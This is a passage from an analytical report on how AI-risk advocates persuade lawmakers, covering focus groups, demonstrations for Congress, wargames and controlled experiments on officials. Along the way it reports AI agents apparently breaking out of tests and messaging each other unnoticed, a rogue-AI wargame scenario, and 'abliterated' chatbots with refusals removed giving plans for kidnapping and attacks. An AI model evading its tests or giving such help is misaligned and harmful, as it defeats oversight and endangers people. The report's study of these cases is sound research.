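4. Specific rules. The Department of Energy would test AI systems, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and keep a "kill switch" for a crisis. The United States would tighten export controls on AI chips, states could pass safety laws if Congress did nothing, and citizens would get more say over data centres.

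In July the script used the executives Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei to make catastrophe believable, but conservatives weren't convinced. In August, Engagious replaced the executives with the story of Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard it, although OpenAI had announced it more than three weeks earlier, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Talk of future catastrophe, which had sounded like scaremongering in July, now seemed plausible.

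The firm hadn't expected to need an incident because it assumed that a speaker who began with people's present worries would earn enough credibility to bring up catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend a similar approach, having found that jobs was the most persuasive theme, but the firm's approach didn't work on conservatives in July. If the result holds up, advocates who start with jobs will still need something to connect unemployment with extinction.

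The result may not hold up, because the groups were small and Engagious gives no scores for the effect. No comparison group heard the July script in August, so we can't tell how the same message would have done after another few weeks of AI news. The August script also differed in other ways. It admitted that the danger sounds like "science fiction" and "Hollywood", and it replaced the argument that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't think was true of themselves, with the more successful argument that AI is dehumanising. Dropping the three executives might also have helped with conservatives. The incident is still the most likely reason for a change this specific, because it bore directly on whether catastrophe was plausible.

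Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against regulation, but by Engagious's own account the arguments were weak. Participants didn't believe the promises of miraculous progress in health, food and the economy, or the claim that AI was an "infinitely patient tutor" for children. The test therefore doesn't show how persuasive the Hugging Face story would remain after a good reply, such as one pointing out that ordinary safeguards made a hundredfold difference.

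Changing people's beliefs about catastrophe may matter less for legislation than it seems, because participants had supported all six rules in July whether or not they feared catastrophe. After the August script, conservatives were "grudgingly willing" to accept regulation and preferred specific rules to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the rules would work. "Who's regulating the regulators?" one woman asked. Conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting advanced chips, and some conservative men feared that American rules would leave China free to do as it liked. Most of those men supported a binding international agreement, which is closer to MIRI's largest request than any of the six rules.

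### Demonstrations on Capitol Hill

Advocates can stage a demonstration without waiting for an incident. CivAI, a non-profit that shows people what AI can do with live software, says this produces evidence that is "simple, intuitive, and incontrovertible". Its staff cloned the voice and image of a state legislator, Lowenthal, who called the presentation a "wake-up call" in Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. Someone who hears their own voice saying things they never said doesn't need an expert to confirm that voice cloning works. In February 2025 the Center for AI Policy held a hands-on exhibition for Congress, and *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025) is its own account of the event.

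The most vivid demonstrations came from NCITE, a counterterrorism research centre at the University of Nebraska at Omaha that works with the Department of Homeland Security. In April 2026, its researchers held a closed-door session where members of the House could type whatever they liked into "abliterated" chatbots, which have had their ability to refuse requests removed. *ICYMI—Politico* (2026), a news report reprinted by the House Committee on Homeland Security, describes the committee's chairman, Andrew Garbarino, asking how to kidnap a member of Congress and getting an answer in under three seconds.

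NCITE returned on 1 September with seven laptop stations. NCITE (2026) recounts how a congressional staffer got a plan for a terrorist attack from one of the chatbots and then typed, "Should I do this?" The chatbot replied, "Yes, you should." The staffer called it "a real wake-up call". Representative Don Bacon, who hadn't known such models existed, discussed with the researchers how to defend against them. Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, thought a briefing paper couldn't match typing the question yourself, which he called "irreplaceable in the eyes of a congressperson".

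Nobody tested Allende's claim, though it may be right. NCITE and the news report describe the reactions of people who had just had a shock, and neither compares them with the reactions of lawmakers who read a paper instead. Neither source covers how accurate the chatbots' answers were. Representative Gabe Evans said that the models answered a question about making a nuclear bomb, but their answers may not have included a working design. The return invitation is firmer evidence, since a committee that was only being polite wouldn't have needed to ask NCITE back.

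The lawmakers saw misuse, which is in one respect the opposite of a takeover. An abliterated chatbot is dangerous because it does whatever its user wants, while the sudden-takeover argument is about systems that stop doing what people want. The chatbot's "Yes, you should" sounds malicious, but a model without refusals will easily agree with its user that a plan it has just written is a good idea. A lawmaker could leave badly frightened and ready to vote for controls on downloadable models without changing their mind at all about whether an AI might act against everyone.

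Nobody can demonstrate a superintelligence taking over. The closest substitute would be a weaker system misbehaving in a laboratory, and the audience would have to generalise from it themselves.

### Rehearsing the crisis

Role-played exercises ask officials to suppose that a crisis has already begun. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports four runs of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency at RAND, an American research organisation. Participants play the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who launched it. A week later, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents launched the attack, have spread around the world and are seizing factories.

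The players first asked who had done it, and in every run they discussed whether it was China. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and mobilised to pre-empt China around Taiwan. A rogue AI would instead have required them to work with China at once to lock down networks, and they couldn't do both. Many thought that once agents had spread as far as they had in the second half, an effective response might be nearly impossible. They wanted backup systems, ways to shut down particular machines and a written plan ready before the crisis, and they thought the government had none of these.

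Note-takers recorded which issues the players raised and which capabilities and plans they wished they had, but didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed. That can't be inferred from what players said during the game, because they had agreed to play along with a scenario in which AI had gone rogue. Only 17 of the 50 participants across the four sessions were current or former government principals or staff, and 11 of those 17 were in the last session. The other 33 participants were analysts.

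An exercise may still convince an official that they need a plan for a rogue AI, even when an argument can't. People hold fire drills in buildings they don't expect to burn down. A civil servant who thinks a rogue AI has a 1% chance of happening can reasonably want a plan for it, particularly after a two-hour exercise in which they didn't have one.

*Intelligence Rising*, a page from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), describes a longer-running game of the same name. Researchers at Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State designed it so that decision-makers could test their assumptions about how AI might develop. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. The facilitators stressed how destabilising races between developers were and how much depended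 on international cooperation. These are informed impressions of what happened during play. Measuring persuasion would require comparing players' views before and after a game.

### Terminator, and two presidents at Camp David

Participants in the August Engagious groups brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator*, *I, Robot* and episodes of *Star Trek*, though the script's mention of Hollywood may have prompted them. Films have made the idea of an AI takeover familiar, so advocates don't have to describe it from scratch, but they leave out the steps that would lead to one. The AI in these stories is often conscious and hostile, and García Martínez met parliamentarians who thought an AI would have to be conscious or evil to scheme. Someone who thinks of *Terminator* may therefore picture a takeover but misunderstand what would cause it, and may decide the danger has gone when they learn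 that chatbots probably aren't conscious.

"That's science fiction" is also a convenient way to end the conversation. It is a poor objection because it only identifies where the listener has met the idea before, but a politician who fears ridicule may not care that it is weak. Acknowledging the resemblance first, as in the Engagious script, may have made it harder for anyone to present it as a new point.

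There is little evidence for the popular stories about films changing leaders' minds. The usual example is *The Day After*, a television drama about a nuclear war that destroys Lawrence, Kansas. Ronald Reagan watched it at Camp David in October 1983, about six weeks before ABC broadcast it. In his *Diary Entry*, Reagan (1983) called it "very effective" and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must have a deterrent and make sure there was never a nuclear war. In a White House memo also titled *The Day After*, Hopkins (1983) predicted "a significant effect on public opinion" and urged the administration to prepare its response. Another *Diary Entry* (1983) shows that by 18 November Reagan considered the film "anti-nuke" propaganda and planned to present it as a reason to keep existing policy.

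Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, led to "a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Another of those events was a briefing on the complete plan for a nuclear attack, which Reagan found "most sobering" and which took place on the same day as his diary entry about propaganda. Wittner, however, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, credits other pressures and reports that Reagan said a nuclear war "cannot be won" in April 1982, well before the film. The diary is excellent evidence that the film upset Reagan but weak evidence that it changed policy, because he found a way to make the film support the policy he already had.

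The evidence that a film influenced Joe Biden is weaker still. Before signing an executive order on AI in October 2023, Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine. Fortune (2023) wrote that the villain "helped inspire" the order, citing Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, who had also watched the film. Reed said that "if he hadn't already been concerned" before it, Biden "saw plenty more to worry about". But Biden was already concerned, and had seen faked images of himself and heard cloned voices. Drezner's *How "Pop Culture Influencing Policy" Stories Can Be Wildly Exaggerated* traces the story to a few lines in a long Associated Press report. That report also described months of preparation, including two Cabinet discussions and two meetings of Biden's science advisers, but other outlets repeated the part about the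 film and left out the meetings.

The same Associated Press report, as carried in PBS's *Watch live*, mentions a more plausible influence. Biden thought the government had been late to deal with social media and that young people were now suffering for it. Some of García Martínez's parliamentarians reasoned in the same way. They were generalising from something that had happened, though it didn't involve rogue AI.

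### If no incident comes first

If officials learn mainly from real cases, the best hope for people who fear a sudden takeover is a period when AI systems can cause a serious incident but are too clumsy to hide it. The Hugging Face agents fit that description. Such a period would help more the longer it lasts and the faster a government can act.

Suppose that such incidents happen at random, about once a year on average, and that the first one persuades the government. The rule it prompts will arrive before the period ends with probability

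P(in time) = 1 − e^−(T − L)

where T is the length of the period in years and L is the delay between incident and enforced rule. If L is longer than T, the probability is zero. The numbers are invented, but they show how much the delay matters:

| Length of the clumsy period | Rule takes 18 months | Rule takes 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 78% | 92% |
| 2 years | 39% | 78% |
| 1 year | 0% | 39% |

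Cutting a year off a government's response time helps as much as having an extra year of warning. A government can do this without believing in a sudden takeover, by drafting rules in advance and agreeing what kind of incident would bring them into force. Smith and colleagues recommend contingency planning because they expect American policy on very advanced AI to develop mainly through crises. Planning won't help in the case Bostrom describes, where the first system to cause serious trouble is already strong enough to win. Anyone who thinks that case is likely has to persuade officials without an incident, and the July groups suggest that this is hard to do with conservatives.

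Advocates who use incidents as evidence must also count quiet years. If an incident is more likely when the danger is real, a year without one is evidence against the danger. Suppose an advocate puts the probability of a serious incident this year at 60% if AI is dangerous and 20% if it isn't. An incident would then triple the odds that AI is dangerous, and a quiet year would halve them (0.4 ÷ 0.8). An advocate who cites the Hugging Face incident as confirmation, but dismisses a quiet 2027 as AI hiding its intentions before a treacherous turn, is counting only the evidence that supports their view.

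A year with few incidents will be hard to interpret, because companies respond to earlier ones. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from other agents, and it has extended its monitoring. If agents stop breaking out of tests, officials won't be able to tell from that record whether the training gave the agents better goals or only taught them not to do the particular things people were watching for.

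A duty to report incidents would at least give them more cases to learn from, including small ones that never reach the news. The Engagious participants supported such a duty even when they didn't fear catastrophe. But a reporting duty might have done little in May 2026, when one team at OpenAI had seen the agents' messages but the leaders who would handle the July outage didn't yet know there was anything to report.

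## How lawmakers respond to evidence: experiments and surveys

NCITE's chatbot demonstrations for Congress had no comparison group, but political scientists have run controlled experiments on officials, mostly about subjects such as rent control and scholarships for military cadets. The largest experiment was about AI, but not about takeover.

### An email to the statehouses

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) report that they and an AI think tank emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and the rest only described the think tank. Each kind came in two versions, one stressing technological competition and the other ethics. The emails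 also invited legislators to a webinar.

Compared with the plain description, expert information increased engagement by 28% and stories increased it by 34%. Schiff and Schiff counted clicks on links together with webinar registration and attendance, so much of the increase could be clicks. The increases are also relative, so if 10 offices in 100 had responded to the plain email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. The competition and ethics versions did equally well with legislators of either party.

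The stories' success was surprising because governments have been setting up task forces and fellowships on the assumption that they lack technical knowledge. Schiff and Schiff suggest that stories help legislators understand an issue quickly. A busy aide can grasp a wrongful arrest in one line, but has to open a fact sheet to find out whether it matters. Any content about AI may also have done as well, since the plain email linked only to the think tank's website, which gave a busy office little reason to click.

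Offices in states that hadn't yet legislated on AI were more likely to respond, and emails about AI are probably much less novel now than they were in 2021. Clicks also don't measure support, and a story that gets an email opened can still make a legislator less likely to vote for the proposal. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories about childcare could reduce state legislators' support for public spending on it, the opposite of what the researchers expected.

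### One sentence from the experts

Lee (2021), in *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, measured officials' positions instead of their clicks. The 690 participants were state and local policymakers, including some legislative staff. Lee chose three disputes where expert findings are awkward for different parties. A random group read one sentence about each finding, for example that economists at several universities had concluded that rent control doesn't increase the overall availability of affordable housing. The others gave their positions without reading these sentences.

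The table shows how far the sentence moved officials toward the experts' view, in points on a 100-point scale.

| Finding | Belief about what experts think | Support for the matching policy |
|---|---|---|
| Needle exchanges don't increase drug use | +10 | +4 |
| Genetically modified food is safe to eat | +8 | +8 |
| Rent control doesn't increase affordable housing | +14 | +9 |

The middle column is less impressive than it looks, because Lee asked officials what experts think just after telling them. The last column matters more. Nine points is about half a step on the officials' seven-point scale, and the 4 points for needle exchanges could be chance. These shifts are small, but they came from only a sentence of evidence. Leaving out the staffers barely changed the estimates. In *Reproducing Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?*, Hicks, Bondi and colleagues reproduced the results almost perfectly.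 *How Research Affects Policy* reports that municipal leaders in Brazil also wanted research and changed their beliefs in response to it.

Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts on average, which Lee takes as a sign that officials try to be accurate. But on rent control, far more Republicans than Democrats already agreed with the experts and so had little room to move. Among officials who didn't yet agree, Lee's figures imply that the sentence persuaded about 41% of the Republicans and 6% of the Democrats. Lee accepts that the experiment can't rule out partisan bias. Knowing more doesn't seem to remove that bias, since Lee, Nyhan and colleagues (2021) found in *More Accurate, But No Less Polarized* that officials had more accurate factual beliefs than the public but were just as divided by party.

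Lee's sentence gave officials no way to judge how good the research was. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* describes an experiment by Daniel Bergan and colleagues that varied the quality of the evidence. They showed 232 elected local officials real evidence on two of four policies. Strong evidence came from several studies with large samples, while weak evidence came from one small study or an anecdote, such as a local news story about a cash assistance programme in Birmingham, Alabama. Strong evidence raised support by about one point out of seven, and weak evidence barely moved it. Ideology sometimes interfered, as when conservatives were less persuaded about cash assistance even by strong evidence.

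The story of Robert Williams is weak evidence by Bergan's standard, but stories like it got as many responses as expertise did from the legislators in Schiff and Schiff's experiment. A story may be enough to get a meeting with an official but not to change the official's position, though this is only a guess because the two experiments used different officials and topics.

### Briefings that put names on bills

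Advocates mostly want public commitments from legislators, and *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer 2018) measured one kind. Zelizer worked in a state legislature as an intern for its Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group with no formal powers. Zelizer offered private meetings to 76 legislators, who all accepted, and briefed each of them on four bills picked at random from 16 veterans' bills. A one-page report covered the problem, the current law, the proposed change and the cost.

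Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills in their briefings and 8.1% of the others. With four bills per meeting, that is about one extra cosponsorship for every five meetings, although the true effect could plausibly be much smaller or nearly twice as large. This is better evidence than ControlAI's record of winning over about one in three lawmakers, because the bills were chosen at random, while ControlAI's record includes no unbriefed group for comparison.

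Zelizer found that briefings increased cosponsorship about as much for bills that reached a floor vote as for other bills. Every legislator would have heard of a bill by the time it reached a vote, which suggests the briefings did more than tell legislators that the bills existed.

One of the 16 bills contained a serious drafting error, and the briefings on it were negative. Among legislators Zelizer hadn't briefed on the bill, 78% cosponsored it and 93% voted for it. Among those Zelizer had briefed, the figures were about 62% and 76%, even though the sponsor had corrected the error by the time of the vote. This is only one bill, and Zelizer singled it out afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. But it suggests that legislators were listening to the content and not just being agreeable to a visitor.

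Briefings worked best on legislators who were already sympathetic. Zelizer scored each legislator by how often they had cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. At the average score, a briefing raised cosponsorship from about 5% to 11%, but at low scores it made little difference. The briefings therefore widened the gap between legislators. An advocate who briefs every legislator about AI might gain more cosponsors but also divide legislators further.

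In another of Zelizer's experiments, a bipartisan caucus of first-term legislators discussed bills picked at random. Discussion raised support most among members of the party opposite the sponsor's. Legislators were normally less willing to back a bill from the other party than one from their own, even when both sponsors' views were equally close to theirs. Discussion nearly removed that gap.

Legislators also learn from colleagues who work near them. When Zelizer briefed one of two legislators who shared an office suite, the other responded nearly 80% as strongly as if they had been briefed too. This happened only for bills that reached the floor, presumably because legislators don't ask colleagues about bills they won't have to vote on. A campaign that counts only the legislators it met may therefore underestimate its effect.

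Older records from the same legislature are relevant to the special AI committee that the anonymous House Democrat wanted after Coxon's resignation. After the legislature abolished its joint committee on veterans in a general reorganisation, the median House member's cosponsorship of veterans' bills fell from 12.5% to 4.7%, with no similar fall for other bills. This fits the idea that legislators take fewer positions when no committee does the reading for them, though it wasn't an experiment.

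Veterans are about the easiest subject Zelizer could have chosen. None of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented veterans, and only one of the bills drew any floor votes against it. Zelizer doubts that a one-page report would change a US senator's position on Obamacare. A bill to restrict AI companies would also face well-paid opposition.

### Confident officials

Ministers often leave the reading to more junior officials. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) surveyed such officials, along with aid agency staff and researchers, at workshops run by the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. Of 526 eligible attendees, 162 completed the survey during coffee and lunch breaks. Each person estimated the effect of a development programme by spreading probability over the possible results, then saw research findings and estimated again.

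The government officials expected larger effects than the researchers did and were more certain about them, although they were less familiar with the programmes. Certainty matters because of the rule for combining an old estimate with a new study:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

k = V(old) ÷ (V(old) + V(study))

V is the variance, a measure of how uncertain each figure is. Suppose an official expects a programme to raise school attendance by 3 points and a study finds 5. If the official and the study are equally uncertain, k is 0.5 and the new estimate should be 4. If the official's variance is a quarter of the study's, k is 0.2 and the new estimate should be 3.4. An overconfident official can therefore learn too little from the study even when applying the rule correctly.

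Vivalt and Coville's participants didn't follow the rule perfectly. They changed their estimates more in response to good news than bad, and they paid too little attention to how precise a study was. In this setting, the two biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the rule allows and to give a range for it that was 31% too narrow. Vivalt and Coville found no evidence that the researchers in the sample did better than the officials. People responded more to a study's precision when they saw its sample size instead of a confidence interval, so an advocate describing a laboratory test of an AI should say how many times it was run.

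A preference for good news could make officials too easily reassured when an AI system passes a safety test. This experiment is only weak evidence for that, because its good news was about anti-poverty programmes that many participants worked on. Officials have less reason to want good news about a chatbot, unless their government hopes to attract a data centre.

### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

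Experiments of this kind produce modest changes, but officials' opinions can shift much further in a year. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, towns and cities in spring 2022 and 504 in May and June 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

| Agreed that government should regulate AI | 2022 | 2023 |
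|---|---|---|
| All officials | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% |

The rise is almost certainly real. With samples this large, chance alone would rarely move the overall figure by more than about 6 points, and the 2023 sample had a slightly higher share of Republicans, which should have lowered support.

Its cause is less clear. ChatGPT is the obvious candidate, but every official lived through its release, so there is no comparison group to show what would have happened without it. Hatz and colleagues also drew a fresh sample for the second survey, so they couldn't check whether the people who had used chatbots were the ones who changed their minds. GPT-4, several image generators and the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause came out in the same period, and the Center for AI Safety published its extinction statement while the second survey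 was under way. Advocacy may have contributed, but these data can't show whether it did, and Hatz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out other influences.

Officials could want regulation without worrying about takeover. Across both surveys, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation. Great-power war, which 56% thought AI would make more likely, was the closest the results came to a global catastrophe. More than half felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI. Most also thought they probably wouldn't have to make any in the next few years, and it is easier to favour rules when someone else will write them.

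### How AI becomes partisan

These local officials differed by party more on what they wanted done about AI than on what they expected from it. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff found a similar pattern among 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 (*How New Issues Become Polarized*). Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted took part, so the sample may lean toward people with an interest in AI. Of the respondents, 65% wanted to start regulating AI now instead of waiting, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans, most of whom preferred softer approaches.

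Jacobson and colleagues also followed four pieces of AI legislation through Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identify four things that can make a new issue partisan: how people define the problem, which remedy they propose, who speaks for it, and which older policy area it gets attached to.

Idaho's 2019 bill on software that assesses defendants before trial shows how much the definition of the problem can matter. Supporters first warned about racial bias, and opponents denied that there was any. The sponsor, a Republican, then objected instead that nobody could see how the software weighed its factors. "At a minimum we need to see inside the black box," he told the committee. The legislature dropped the requirement to prove that the software was unbiased, kept the requirement to disclose how it worked, and passed the bill unanimously.

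In Illinois, lawmakers' support for regulating AI in job interviews varied with the remedy. A 2019 law required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews and to get their consent, and it passed with support from both parties. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race.

Colorado's legislature split along party lines in 2021 over AI in insurance pricing, after insurers testified on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other. A year later, a stricter bill on facial recognition won more Republican votes. All six academics who testified supported it, which may have helped, since legislators from both parties said they would listen to academics on specific AI questions. But the bill may also have gained votes because a police chiefs' association wanted a pause and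 the software's makers had few allies. Jacobson and colleagues studied only laws that passed, so they may have missed the cases where partisanship did the most damage.

The sudden-takeover argument has the advantage of describing a new problem that the parties haven't spent decades fighting over. That would fit the AP-NORC survey, in which Democrats and Republicans gave similar priority to keeping AI under human control. The remedies are more likely to split the parties. An office that licenses frontier AI, which MIRI asked the Senate for in 2023, is the kind of formal regulation that divided these legislators. And if even a duty to report applicants' race can lose Republican votes, advocates shouldn't assume that modest requests will avoid opposition.

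### Evidence about something that hasn't happened

Senninger and Seeberg, in *Which Information Do Politicians Pay Attention To?*, list four kinds of information that may draw politicians to a problem: public concern, attention from rival parties, news stories and statistics. The risk of an AI takeover can generate the first three before any takeover happens, but not statistics, since there is no annual rate of takeovers for a government to try to reduce.

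The same gap limits what advocates can learn from Bergan's experiment. Researchers can produce several large studies of rent control because many cities have tried it. They can also study parts of the takeover argument, such as whether AI models deceive the people testing them, and officials would probably respond to a good body of research on deception much as they did to research on housing. But Uuk and colleagues judged the evidence on the properties needed for a takeover to be only "weakly plausible", which may put it closer to the evidence that had little effect on officials. Studies of deception also do little to persuade someone who doubts that AI could take over quickly.

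Lee's results apply only where experts agree. An advocate can't truthfully tell a legislator that scientists have concluded AI will seize control, only that many leading researchers consider it a serious possibility and others think it far-fetched. Lee didn't test a message like that. It might shift opinions a little, or it might let each official choose the experts they prefer.

Under Vivalt and Coville's rule, k shrinks toward zero as a study's variance grows, so an official who sees very poor evidence should barely change their estimate. An official who thought a takeover very unlikely would still think so, which would be reasonable if the evidence were that uninformative. But the people in the experiment gave imprecise studies too much weight, so a real official might overreact to a single laboratory result, whether frightening or reassuring.

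Zelizer's briefings are more relevant to AI than they might seem, because they mainly explained what a bill would do. A page can explain a registry of AI chips, its cost and the current law as easily as a cadet's scholarship. Legislators who are already uneasy about AI but don't know what to sign would be the most likely to respond. For the rest, a briefing on the bill would not change the larger disagreement.

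Idaho's legislators faced a similar disagreement. A lawyer speaking for the state's criminal defence lawyers told them that the existing bail system was unfair now, while the trouble with algorithms was "a theoretical potential problem". They didn't have to decide whether he was right, because disclosure was worth having either way. Advocates can look for AI measures that are also worth having whoever is right, and the chip registry may be one. Disclosure would reveal less about a modern AI model than it did about Idaho's software, though. Idaho could order people to hand over documents that explained the software, but the developers of a large neural network have no document that explains what it will do.

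## What happened when advocates briefed lawmakers on extinction

Nobody has run an experiment like Zelizer's on briefings about AI extinction. The evidence comes from advocates who attended the meetings and counted their own successes, often while raising money for more meetings.

### Congressional staffers in 2023

In May and June 2023, Akash Wasil, who was working on projects at the Center for AI Safety, had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers about AI risk. Wasil had little policy experience and first asked 10 to 20 people in AI governance for advice. Most thought the idea was important but confusing, and one prominent person said not to go. Wasil describes this in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with questions from a forum user called hath.

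Advocates got most of their meetings by sending a short mass email to staffers who covered technology. Most replies came from legislative assistants and correspondents, who rank below an office's legislative director. Many were desperate to catch up on AI and asked what a large language model is, or how many companies build the most advanced systems. Others asked about deepfakes, or how to regulate AI without stifling innovation or losing to China.

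Few staffers dismissed extinction as science fiction, though Wasil had expected them to. Some were already worried. Staffers often said they were glad someone else was thinking about it, but that neither they nor their member of Congress planned to. About one office in ten was considering a bill of its own or a major role in someone else's. Wasil counted about four staffers who cared a lot about extinction and were in a position to help with legislation, and thinks most of the trip's value came from finding them.

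These meetings were a limited test of the sudden-takeover argument, because Wasil included loss of control, superintelligence and self-improving AI in a longer list of dangers and rarely made them the main point. Wasil would emphasise them more if doing the meetings again.

A commenter who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 doubted that the staffers' interest meant much. The commenter wrote that offices hire many staffers for their skill at pretending to listen, and that the members with the least power are the easiest to meet. The commenter also pointed out that Wasil's account hadn't mentioned committees and their chairs, who decide which bills survive. Wasil agreed about the committees, and had already warned that staffers won't tell visitors they have wasted everyone's time. Better evidence of interest came from actions that took some effort, such as when a few staffers sent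 Wasil drafts their offices were working on or made introductions, including to two members of Congress.

The Center for AI Policy, which Wasil helped in its early stages, had about six full-time-equivalent staff and held 406 congressional meetings in under two years. Its director, Green-Lowe, concedes that an unwelcome group can usually get a meeting or two because it is "easier for Congress to humor such groups" than to offend them. As evidence that the center was doing more than being humored, Green-Lowe reports repeat meetings with senior aides, requests for advice and three offices that accepted edits to their AI bills. None of the three bills passed, though that Congress passed very little legislation. By 2025 the center was warning that it would close within 30 days unless it found new donors.

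Its model law would have required outside audits of the most advanced AI and let a government office block any system it found unsatisfactory. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December 2026 Congress had three serious bills that would give a new regulator the power to block dangerous models. The meetings may have helped make lawmakers receptive to such bills. But MIRI had asked the Senate for a licensing office in 2023, before most of those meetings, so the bills' resemblance to the model law is weak evidence that the meetings influenced them.

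### What a British signatory agrees to

ControlAI asks British parliamentarians for a public commitment because lawmakers can be polite to a visitor without agreeing to anything. Its staff email parliamentarians cold and keep following up. García Martínez found that nobody got angry about this and some were grateful. Usually two staff members then give a 45-minute briefing. ControlAI puts the names and faces of parliamentarians who sign the commitment on its website, then encourages them to speak publicly and act in Parliament.

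The statement lawmakers sign attributes the warning about extinction to scientists and company heads. The signatories themselves agree only that superintelligence would threaten security, that specialised AI helps growth, innovation and public services, and that Britain should keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI.

Signatories don't have to estimate the probability of extinction, support a ban or back any particular bill. The statement doesn't mention how fast a takeover might happen or AI hiding its goals. Labour MPs who sign are asking only that their own party's government keep a promise. Signing still carries some risk of ridicule, especially for the first few signatories, but it is a smaller step than the phrase "lawmakers who recognise extinction risk" suggests.

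Supporters can also have other reasons for signing. Luciana Berger, a Labour member of the House of Lords, was leading the campaign when Fortune interviewed her for *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). She began with Britain's dependence on American and Chinese AI, though she also spoke of an existential risk. For her, success would include formal recognition of superintelligence as a threat and "serious and significant investment" in British AI. A supporter could want most of these things while thinking extinction very unlikely.

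### Half of whom?

By mid-May 2025, about a third of the parliamentarians whom García Martínez had briefed supported the campaign. By 5 May 2026, ControlAI had 125 signatories, 93 in Westminster and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In an assessment published that month, lgonza and a co-author reported more than 160 meetings and a conversion rate of 48.5%.

That rate applies to a small group, as the table shows.

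| Measure | Share | Out of whom |
|---|---|---|
| Have signed | 7–9% | All UK parliamentarians |
| Have had a briefing | About 9% | All UK parliamentarians |
| Sign after a briefing | 48.5% | Those who accepted a meeting and had not already signed |

The top row is a range because lgonza's figure of 8.9% seems to be based on the wrong total. It implies about 1,400 parliamentarians, roughly the size of the Commons and the Lords together. Including the 279 seats in the other three legislatures lowers the share to about 7%.

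ControlAI began by cold-emailing every UK lawmaker, according to its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026). About nine in ten still haven't had a briefing. Lawmakers who accept one are probably more curious about AI than those who ignore several emails, so the conversion rate would probably fall if ControlAI briefed the rest.

The conversion rate also leaves out people who signed by email or before their meeting started, and there seem to be many of them. If ControlAI had met 160 parliamentarians who hadn't yet signed, a 48.5% rate would have produced about 78 signatures, so the other 47 or so must have come some other way. lgonza estimates that emails from constituents account for perhaps five to ten. Other signers may have followed colleagues, as the legislators who shared an office suite did in Zelizer's experiment.

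These extra signatures make it harder to tell what the briefings do. ControlAI's campaign clearly caused people to sign, since hardly anyone signs a statement they have never seen, but it is unclear whether the 45-minute explanation matters or whether being asked is enough. If dozens of parliamentarians signed without the explanation, some of those who heard it would presumably have signed anyway. ControlAI could test this by sending a random group only the statement and a two-line request, then comparing how many sign with how many sign after a briefing.

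ControlAI has reported no measure of belief either, so its figures don't show whether a signatory became alarmed about superintelligence at the meeting or already thought the statement sensible.

The rise from one in three to nearly one in two has several possible causes. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez says the first signature was the hardest to get. Support grew steadily to about 40 or 50 supporters, and then recruiting became easier as supporters introduced colleagues and newcomers saw people they trusted on the list. García Martínez also credits outside events, particularly sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. The two rates may not be comparable, because the earlier account doesn't mention excluding people who had already signed.

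The statement gained signatures more slowly in 2026, although García Martínez wrote early that year that the message was spreading "faster and faster". The total rose from about 25 in May 2025 to just over 100 in December, or roughly 11 a month, and then to 125 the following May, or about five a month. ControlAI may have been running out of easy recruits. It was also putting more effort into arguing for a ban on superintelligence, which the statement doesn't mention, so the slowdown need not mean that the campaign was failing.

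Later steps have involved fewer people. By lgonza's count, the briefings led to 20 public statements about extinction risk from superintelligence. They also led to two debates in the House of Lords in January 2026. In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, a supporter, drafted an amendment to a cybersecurity bill with ControlAI's input. The amendment would let the government order data centres or AI models to shut down in an emergency, and would require a report that considered superintelligence as a possible cause of such an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties sponsored it. By early May the Commons hadn't yet considered it.

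### Eight other campaigns

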